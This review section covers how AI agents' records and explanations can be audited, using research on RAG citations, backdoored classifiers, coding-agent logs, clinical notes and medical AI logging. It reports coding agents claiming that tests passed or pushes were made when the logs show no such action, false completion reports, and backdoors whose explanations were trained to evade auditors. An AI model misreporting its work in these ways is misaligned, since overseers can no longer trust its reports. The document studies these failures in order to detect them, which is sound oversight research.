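One experiment added short phrases from a model's answers to other documents, then had the model answer again. A model that cites a document for its content should have no reason to switch to one that merely contains the phrase. Among new answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, cited the altered document 57% of the time when that document was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 12% of the time when it was chosen at random.

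In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of this answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57% because both the model and the scoring method differed.

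Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same cases without the planted words as a control. This mattered when they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the rate at which new answers cited that passage was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited. With the planted words, the new answers cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like severe unfaithfulness without the control.

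A model that cites the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check the cases by hand. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web-based questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 percentage points, but it might have missed a smaller one.

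Another of Wallat and colleagues' conditions is more useful for the metformin record. If the relevant information in a cited document is changed, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. An auditor could change the limit in a test copy of the formulary from 30 to 20 and rerun the case. If the agent still cites the formulary for a limit of 30, it isn't using the text it retrieved and may be relying on a limit it learned in training.

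### Grounded, supporting, causing

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested how much an auditor can learn from explanations when someone has tampered with the model. An attacker trains a backdoor into a model so that it works normally until a secret trigger appears in the input, then gives the answer the attacker chose. Liu and Zou put backdoors into two models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, using five datasets and four kinds of attack, for 40 combinations. The auditor could only send inputs and read outputs, and had 256 clean examples but no information about the trigger.

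In their first check, the model gives a category and a one-sentence summary of its reason. The check calculates the share of the summary's content words that appear in the input and the summary's similarity to the closest clause of the input. The score is 1 minus the higher of these two values, so a high score means the summary has little connection to the input. The auditor flags scores that are unusually high compared with those for clean examples in the same category.

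Without the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded in every combination with reported figures. With it, the success rate fell to 1.9% or less in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the check never flagged more than 3.7% of clean inputs. The worst result was on news articles, where one kind of attack on one model still succeeded 50% of the time.

The check was much weaker when the attacker also trained the model to give explanations that fitted the input. In a test on news articles, between 69% and 92% of these attacks got past it, even when the auditor accepted false alarms on 10% of clean inputs. Liu and Zou then added a second check, in which the model gives exact quotations from the article, then classifies the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article. If the quotations support the category, the model should choose the same category from them alone.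 Adding this check reduced the attacks' success rate to between 46% and 63%. Allowing 20% false alarms reduced it only to between 43% and 51%.

At least half of the attacks still succeeded in a separate analysis of cases where the model had quoted the article exactly, so invalid quotations don't explain the remaining attacks. The second check also relies on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, a limitation Liu and Zou acknowledge.

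They distinguish three levels at which an auditor can test an explanation:

| Level | Question about the metformin record | Liu and Zou's result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the input | Do the chart and formulary contain what the record cites? | Strong signal |
| Supporting the decision | Would the agent recommend stopping if it had only the cited items? | Partial signal |
| Causing the decision | Did the cited items lead to the recommendation? | Open problem |

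The strong result at the first level may not carry over to ordinary agents, because it came from models whose explanations often had little connection to the input after the trigger changed their answer. An agent that acts on the nurse's note but cites the eGFR and the formulary is more like the camouflaged models, because its stated evidence is real and relevant. Its record would pass a grounding check, so the auditor would still need the perturbation test that removes the note.

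## Coding agents' reports compared with logs they did not write

Source checks test what an agent claims to have read, but a record also describes what the agent did. The largest body of field data on agents' actions comes from coding agents, whose software saves every tool call next to the agent's own account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the two in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, 82.9% of them from Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions include any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters, so the researchers could see little more of the agents' reasoning than an outside auditor could.

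### Plan, log and report

The study compares three records of each session: the plan the agent stated before or during the work, the execution log, and the agent's self-report, which is its final message to the developer. Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims from the final message and most of the planned steps.

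In a constructed example, an agent announces that it will read a configuration file, edit the code and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and reads that file again, but never runs the tests. In its final message, it claims to have completed all three planned steps.

| Record | Sequence of action types |
|---|---|
| Plan (P) | read, write, execute |
| Log (L) | read, read, write, read |
| Report (R) | read, write, execute |

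The formulas use LCS(X, Y), the length of the longest sequence that appears in both X and Y in the same order, with gaps allowed. |X| is the number of items in X.

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P| = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / |L| = 1 − 2/4 = 0.50

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R| = 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work, as it does here. The sequences don't record which file or command was involved, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would have a divergence of zero.

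Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, omission averaged 0.906, which means that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability. They gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, and scored the list against the log:

F1 = 2 × (correct items) / (items listed + actions in the log)

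The average score was 0.202.

### What an omission of 0.906 measures

Each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if all four claims matched different actions, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The median omission in the study was 0.949, which is what three matched claims on 59 actions would give. (The average is lower because a report on a short session can cover more of it.) The headline figure therefore mostly reflects how brief the reports are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log, and argue that the finding is how much shorter it is and what it leaves out. Their measure doesn't show what the reports leave out, only how much.

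The matching rule also overstates omission when a report summarises. "Updated all twelve test files" counts as a reference to one action, although a developer would understand it to cover twelve. A model handled the claims that simple rules couldn't place, and it matched them to actions too readily, which understates omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider only this second error when they call their figure conservative, but given both errors, the true figure could be higher or lower.

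Recoverability has much the same ceiling. A list of four correct items, compared with a log of 59 actions, has an F1 score of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.127. The median score was 0.143 and the average was 0.202. If every item on a list was correct, a score of 0.202 would mean that the list covered 11% of the actions. The paper describes the average as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 isn't the share of actions recovered.

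A complete record rarely needs to contain everything that happened. Most developers need to know about a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work in a shared project, but not about each file the agent opened. Suppose two reports on a 59-action session each make four claims that match the log. One names four files that the agent read, and the other names three edits and a forced push. Both have an omission rate of 0.93. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 commands in the logs, 0.3% of all actions, looked irreversible, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. Their omission rate gives these commands the same weight as file reads, so it can't show whether agents reported them.

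An auditor could make the measure more useful by listing in advance the actions a report must mention, such as deletions, failed tests and changes outside the task, and measuring omission only for those. For the metformin agent, the list would include every change to an order and every message to the pharmacy, but not every chart page it read.

A brief report is also a poor indicator of whether a session went badly. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper's abstract describes omission as independent of later correction, which isn't quite what the results show.

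### Do reports drift back to the plan?

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had announced, and average divergence was 0.357. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent may drop a step because of what it learned from reading the code.

Median repair was exactly zero across the 2,327 sessions for which it could be calculated, and repair was positive in 38.7% of them, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.548. Reports tracked the log when agents followed their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports move back towards the plan as the work departs from it.

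Part of this pattern follows from the formulas, whatever the agents write. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any sequence that the report shares with the plan then also appears in the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, the highest possible repair depends on divergence:

repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

The constructed example is exactly at this limit (0.33 × 3/3). In a session with little divergence, positive repair can only be small, so some correlation would appear even if reports had no tendency to follow the plan.

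Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of all three records, and the correlation kept 95% of its strength, but this doesn't remove the limit. A better test would replace each report with one of the same length from an unrelated session and recalculate the correlation. Only the amount by which the real correlation exceeds the recalculated one would be evidence of drift.

The measure is also coarse. A report with four claims allows few possible values, and in a hand check of 171 extracted plan steps, 33 weren't in the agent's text. The drift is still plausible, because an agent writing its final message has the plan in its context and may reuse the plan's wording. The researchers add that the result doesn't show intent or prove that the reports are wrong about outcomes.

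### Claims with no action behind them

A report that leaves out most of the work can still be accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give several examples of claims that the log doesn't support:

| Claim in the final message | Actions in the log |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and text searches through test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Reads, three edits and a status check, but no push |
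| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated test run, but none that creates a pull request (a proposal to merge code) |

Across the whole dataset, 35.3% of claims came out as unsupported. The researchers report this figure but draw no conclusion from it, because the model that judged many of the claims failed a check. They took 99 of its verdicts, hid them, and coded the same claims by hand:

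| Hand coding | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model credited the agent with 37 claims that were rejected in the hand coding, and made the opposite error seven times.

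Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich infer that 35.3% is a lower bound. The direction of the errors supports this, but a corrected figure can't be calculated from the sample, because it was spread across the model's verdict categories, didn't represent all claims, and left out those settled by fixed rules. An unsupported claim may also still be true. For example, if the agent created pull request 117 in an earlier session, the command wouldn't appear in this session's log.

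Studies of set tasks have found fewer problems. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed 13 exaggerated reports. For the two agents whose tool calls the author's software could read, the agent had run the tests before its final message in all 288 steps. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined runs in which an agent marked its work as verified, and looked for a relevant check after the last change to the code. That check was missing in 22 of 510 runs in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 in the other. These figures count runs rather than claims, so they aren't comparable with the 35.3%. The second study's only reviewer was also an AI assistant that could see the overall results as it worked.

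When an agent reports that "all tests pass", an auditor needs to check that the last test in the log came after the last edit. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with their logs. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

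Even a test command run at the right time may not run any tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a helper script that could finish with the message "all tests clean" when the program that runs the tests was missing. The researchers caused this failure deliberately, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. A log containing only that message would appear to confirm the agent's claim, but a count of the tests that ran would expose the problem.

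### False reports that developers noticed

Another way to find false reports is to look for developers who objected to them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, using GPT-5.4 to extract and classify episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118. People reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

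In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by declaring success too early. For example, an agent might say that an upload or deployment had worked, and the next message would show that it hadn't. The figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, so it excludes false claims that nobody noticed and those that a developer fixed without telling the agent. The study isn't fully independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, since 5,785 of its sessions also come from SWE-chat.

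Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, and 20.36% in code editors, where they follow the work more closely. The tools and tasks also differed, so how developers work may not be the cause of the gap.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so the larger share doesn't mean that agents made more false reports. The growth was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed command-line tools and editors separately. Command-line sessions have more misreporting and became more common over time, which may explain part of the rise.

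The conversation showed a resolution for only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself unprompted. A hospital that lets an agent work unsupervised would have no one to raise such objections.

### Claiming to have finished

Before these studies, the research organisation Transluce had already reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model produced false claims of having run code, when it had no tool for doing so. A record of its tool calls would have been enough to refute such a claim.

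Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define a related failure. They call a run "completion-unfaithful" if the agent's final report claims or strongly implies that it completed the task as required, but its actions don't support that conclusion. Despite the name, this is a failure of accuracy, because the report's claim is about what the agent did rather than why.

An agent can still report honestly on a task it couldn't finish. Suppose the metformin agent's formulary lookup fails, and it relies on a rule it remembers from training. The run is faithful by the definition if the agent discloses this in its record, but unfaithful if it cites the formulary as though the lookup had worked, even if the remembered rule is correct. The execution log would show the failed lookup, so an auditor could catch the false citation without knowing the agent's reasoning.

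To study the failure, Xu and colleagues gave three small open-weight models some tasks that they could complete and others that they couldn't, for instance because a file was unreadable. People then read the final reports. The dataset has 3,210 runs, of which 940 are unfaithful, but this share isn't a natural rate, because the researchers collected extra runs to balance the two groups. The effect of the instructions is more informative. In a separate set of runs on test tasks, the share of unfaithful runs depended heavily on the prompt:

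| Model | Told not to give up easily | Neutral prompt | Told to report limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 73.6% | 33.1% |

An operator can therefore reduce false claims of completion with one instruction, though about a third of runs remained unfaithful. These models are much weaker than the agents companies deploy, and the researchers designed many of the tasks to fail, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

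Xu and colleagues' main contribution is a detector that reads the model's internal activity during the run. Its discrimination score was 0.91 to 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5. When the detector flagged a risk, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence, which cut the rate of unfaithful runs by an average of 41 percentage points. An outside auditor of a hosted model can't use this method, because the provider doesn't share the internal activity.

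The comparison methods in the same study, in which a language model judges the runs from text alone, are closer to an auditor's position. DeepSeek-V3.2's discrimination was 0.76 to 0.79 when it saw only the final report and 0.81 to 0.84 when it also saw the full log. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the full log made little difference on two of the three models and lowered discrimination from 0.79 to 0.72 on the third. Both judges are old, and a current model might use a long log better. The results still suggest that asking a judge for an overall verdict on the whole log is a poor substitute for checking specific claims against specific actions.

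### The Agent Execution Record and its reconciler

The Agent Execution Record, the format in which an agent states its intent, observation and inference at every step, comes with a design for such checks. Vispute and Kadam pair the agent's own entries with logs from three interceptors, which are programs that capture activity as it passes through them:

1. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and its result. The agent can't distinguish the wrapper from the real tool.
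2. A trap in the command shell (the program that runs typed commands) logs each command and its arguments before it runs.
3. A background process logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working directories.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the session, a program called the reconciler matches the logs with the agent's record to find hidden actions, which the record omits, and invented actions, which don't appear in the logs. For each matched pair, it compares the tool names and then the inputs.

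Comparing the inputs an agent reports with those in the log catches errors that counting actions would miss. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when the request it sent specified Ashburn. The agent did run a search with the right tool, but any conclusion about Montreal would rest on data from Ashburn. A reviewer could find this mistake without knowing the agent's reasoning.

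The reconciler gives each session a fidelity score between 0 and 1 and writes it into the record, so that the agent can't set it. The paper lists five components of the score but gives no formula for combining them: the coverage of tool calls, the coverage of shell commands, the rate at which tool names match, the rate of invented calls and the rate of hidden calls. None of the five measures mismatched inputs, so the Montreal error might not lower the score, although the reconciler would still report it.

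The score, like omission, gives every action the same weight. If an agent made 200 tool calls and left one out of its record, coverage would be 99.5% whether the missing call read a file or deleted a database. An auditor should therefore look at the list of mismatches before the score.

The interceptors also miss some actions. When an agent writes a program and runs it, the shell log contains the command that started the program but not what the program did. The file log would show any changes the program made in the watched directories, but a message it sent over the network could be missing from all three logs. The logs are also independent of the agent but not of the team that runs the interceptors. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from 90 studies that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

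Vispute and Kadam have barely tested the design. They mention a preliminary deployment on an agent that diagnoses faults in company systems, but report no fidelity scores or rates of hidden or invented calls from it. They plan to measure, among other things, the average score, the types of mismatch and whether longer investigations score worse. The paper does not show how often the reconciler would raise a false alarm.

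Such comparisons can raise false alarms. In a small test, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by agents that they had fixed a fault. A program searched the named file for the described change, and four claims failed. In two, the change was in a different file. In another, the file name was right, but the file was in a directory that the program hadn't been told to search. In the fourth, the change was present and the program's reason for rejecting it wasn't documented, so the failure couldn't be reproduced. At least one of the four mismatches was therefore caused by the checker rather than the agent. A mismatch is a reason to look at the files, but it doesn't prove that the agent invented its work.

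### People who check the steps

People have to review what such tools find, and they struggle to check an agent's work even when every step is available. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its steps with explanations and screenshots.

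In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent reported that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the report, but the cart held two. Reading the report more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, because it was the agent's own description of its action.

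The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible sequence of steps can hide one that was badly executed.

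For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
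|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface raised confidence more than accuracy. Participants caught no more wrong answers with it, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display. Participants who missed an error became more confident that the answer was right. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the overall effect on confidence includes zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers barely excludes it.

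The checklists in the new interface may explain the result. The researchers wrote them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, whether or not it had. This made the agent's claims look as if they had been checked. Ticks based on intercepted actions might have had a different effect, but the study didn't test them.

Better displays help people find information. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new interface with eight people, and it raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 80% to 93% and cut the average time from 145 to 90 seconds. A low score of 50% on the old interface contributed to the difference. The participants looked up what an agent had done, but didn't have to judge whether it had done the task properly. An auditor needs to do both, and the second seems much harder to support.

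In interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they struggled to review code written by agents, and that one of their rules of thumb was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. For developers who rely on this rule, "All tests pass" is the most important claim in an agent's report to verify. A reporting tool could use the log to print beside that claim the time of the last edit, the time of the last test run and the number of tests that ran.

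## Clinical records: notes compared with recordings, and logs of medical AI

Software doesn't log a doctor's visit with a patient the way it logs a coding agent's tool calls, so researchers have had to put observers or recorders in the room to check whether doctors' notes match what they did. These studies show how accurate people's own records are in the setting where a medication agent would work.

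### Physicians' notes and what observers saw

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency medicine residents (licensed doctors in specialist training) through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. Trained observers ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist as the doctor performed it, and audio recorders captured the conversation. The doctors thought the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and learned its real purpose only afterwards. The researchers then checked the physical examination and the review of systems (questions about symptoms in each body system) in each electronic note against the observations and recordings.

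The notes listed a median of 14 body systems in the review of systems, but the recordings supported a median of 5. The researchers could confirm 755 of the 1,961 listed systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which they counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored that statement, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

For the physical examination, they confirmed 760 of 1,429 entries (53.2%). They counted only entries an observer could verify. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified because the doctor has to use a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

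Most of the unconfirmed examinations had little to do with the patient's complaint. This table shows how many of the recorded examinations the observers could not confirm:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose and throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
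| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When the examination matched the complaint, 7 of 101 entries lacked confirmation, compared with 75 of 155 when it didn't. An overall error rate hides this difference, just as a coding agent's omission rate counts an unrecorded forced push the same as an unrecorded file read.

The observers may have missed some examinations, since most were undergraduates and they weren't always with the doctor. But the researchers gave doctors the benefit of the doubt when counting, and the doctors knew somebody was watching. All nine doctors trained in the same residency programme, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

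In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) used unannounced standardized patients, people trained to play a particular case, who secretly recorded their visits to 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The physicians' 105 notes included 181 findings that never took place and omitted 455 that did, or about 1.7 false entries and 4.3 omissions per note. At least one error appeared in 90% of the notes.

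Payment may explain some of the false entries. US rules introduced in 1995 tied reimbursement to documentation, and in Weiner and colleagues' study, 21 notes justified a higher bill than the recording did, while only four justified a lower one. This imbalance is consistent with pressure to document more, similar to how a bonus for each reported factor led the simulated agent to inflate its reports. Berdahl and colleagues also point to templates and auto-filled text, but they couldn't separate the two explanations because they didn't collect billing data.

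Activities can also go unrecorded. The 2009 review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of notes with audio recordings. The notes recorded 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the occasions when doctors gave advice on stopping smoking. They rarely included such advice when the doctor hadn't given it. An auditor therefore needs separate rates of invented and missing entries for each kind of item.

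*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), a newer study of 49 recorded primary care visits, found the same problem. Thirty-one notes matched the transcript on the issues that patients raised, and 21 matched it on the issues that clinicians raised, although clinicians may not have raised any in some visits.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which researchers can check against a recording in the same way. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe on video of 100 simulated conversations in which patients went through their medicines. The scribe got 2,114 of 2,160 details right, or 98%. Of its 46 errors, 36 were false entries and 10 were omissions.

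When the scribe had only the sound, its accuracy fell to 81% and omissions rose from 10 to 358. Accuracy fell most for the strength and form of a drug, from 97% to 28%, because these conversations convey many details visually as well as in speech. Researchers who check a note against audio alone also can't detect that it omits a dose the patient showed on a packet but never read aloud.

Evaluations in ordinary clinics often have no recording to compare the notes with. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped them write, looking for omissions and invented content. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark is unlikely to notice that the note omits it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) also relied on doctors auditing their own notes. It argues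 that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary, although comparing a note with a recording doesn't require access to the model.

Other studies score the quality of notes instead of counting errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Reviewers may also rate a note as thorough because it is long and well organised, so a high thoroughness score doesn't establish that the note includes everything important.

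*For the record*, a review from September 2026, points out that unlike a transcript, which has to match what people said, a clinical record requires judgement about what to leave out. It also warns that omissions and invented content can be serious enough to change a patient's care.

### What a recording can't show about clinical reasons

These comparisons check the notes' account of what was said and done. A recording can show whether the doctor asked about chest pain. An observer can confirm that the doctor put a stethoscope to the patient's chest, but usually not that the lungs sounded clear.

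Reasons are even harder to check against a recording. Suppose a doctor writes that antibiotics were unnecessary because the illness looked viral. The recording might include the doctor telling the patient the same thing, but that would only repeat the claim. The doctor could have decided this because they wanted to finish the visit quickly, and might not know it, like the shoppers who denied that position influenced their choice of stockings.

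A recording of a visit can sometimes refute the reason a doctor's note gives for a decision. If the note says the decision was based on the patient not having a fever, but nobody asked about fever or took a temperature, the stated reason relies on a check that didn't happen. If the doctor did take a temperature, the reading may still not have affected the decision.

### MedLog: an entry for each use of a model

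Designers of medical AI can choose which program writes the record and how much of the decision happens outside the language model. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) proposes MedLog, which changes only how the record is written. MedLog is modeled on syslog, a standard way for computers to log events, and creates one entry each time a medical AI model is used.

Each entry has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, later outcomes, and user feedback. Reasoning traces and uncertainty estimates belong under internal artifacts, which are optional. No field is specifically for rejected alternatives.

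The surrounding software writes the entry in stages. It sends an opening message with the inputs when the model starts, then adds the output, and may add the patient's outcome days later. Each message goes to a separate collector through a channel that only accepts new data. A failed call therefore still leaves an entry, unless the software never sent the opening message. A hospital could look for missing entries by comparing the number of entries with the number of calls on the model provider's bill.

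Noori and colleagues used MedLog in four places:

| Place | Use | Days | Patients | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicting deterioration in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Monitoring tetanus with wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Reporting on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicting whether patients will attend | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

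Doctors in Bern had complained about frequent alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates in patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors these early alarms.

The log also showed a problem that doctors couldn't see at the bedside. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the model predicted lower risk when the last laboratory results were older. The researchers found this by comparing inputs, outputs and outcomes, without any explanation from the model. The association may partly reflect real differences between the patients, because doctors may order fewer tests for those who look well. Rerunning the model on the same patient with older results would separate the effect of the results' age from those differences.

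These deployments show that hospitals can log AI use at scale and learn from the logs, but they don't test whether a written justification is faithful. For a medication agent, a MedLog entry would preserve what the auditor needs to rerun the case, including the chart, the prompt and the model version. It would store the agent's stated reason as part of the output, without checking it.

### ClinGuard: checking a proposal before it takes effect

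ClinGuard, by Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), sits between an agent and the hospital's systems. If the agent proposes sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility, for example, a separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against a frozen copy of the relevant data and a dated version of the hospital's policies before the referral is sent.

The program works through five checks:

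1. Is the agent allowed to do this and see these data?
2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Does the proposal meet the policy's requirements?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. Has a named person taken responsibility, and signed where necessary?

The program then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. When a check fails, it attaches a reason code. The decision record lists the evidence, the policies that applied, the alternatives considered, the verdict and who confirmed it.

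The reason code is faithful, which a language model's justification may not be. If the code gives a missing signature as the reason for blocking a referral, the missing signature caused the block, and anyone with the same data and rules can repeat the check. But the code explains only the verdict, not why the agent chose that facility, and any alternatives the agent lists are still self-reports.

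In the metformin case, ClinGuard could confirm that the record cites an eGFR of 28 and the current formulary rule, and approve the recommendation. The result would be the same whether or not the nurse's note had influenced the agent.

The frozen data preserve the agent's input even if the laboratory later corrects a result. ClinGuard protects its records with signatures and a hash chain that the hospital keeps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a privileged insider could still truncate or replace the log.

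They also stress that this is a proof of concept. They ran worked examples on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records, not in live care. They have proposed a pilot at Duke University but do not yet claim that ClinGuard improves safety or saves work.

### Decision2Care: fixed rules applied to probabilities

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes written decisions. Its agent, Decision2Care, works up emergency patients by answering two fixed types of question. One type lists options, such as possible diagnoses or next steps, and the model returns a probability for each. The other is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now.

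A separate controller turns the answers into actions. It takes the most probable next step, and orders a test if the probability is at least 0.5. The software logs each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities, and the rule the controller applied. An average case involves 233 questions.

One of their patients had pain in the upper right abdomen after gallbladder removal, caused by a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder and 0.05 to an embolism. The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see which result changed the estimate, but the log doesn't explain why the model suspected an inflamed gallbladder in a patient who no longer had one.

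The log is a better source of rejected alternatives than a list the agent writes afterwards, because the controller chose the next step by comparing the probabilities it records. But the log can contain only the options the designers included. Unlike the list of next steps, the list of possible diagnoses after each step comes from a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect what the agent does. Bao and colleagues observed that the final diagnosis changed at the same step as the leading candidate or at the next one, which suggests that the two are related.

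They tested Decision2Care on 546 past admissions covering 12 diseases, and compared it with an agent that reasons in text.

| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds |
| Text agent with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds |
| Text agent with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds |
| Text agent with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds |

The design that was easier to audit was about five points less accurate than the best text agent. More than half of the gap between it and the two stronger models came from one disease, inflammation of the gallbladder.

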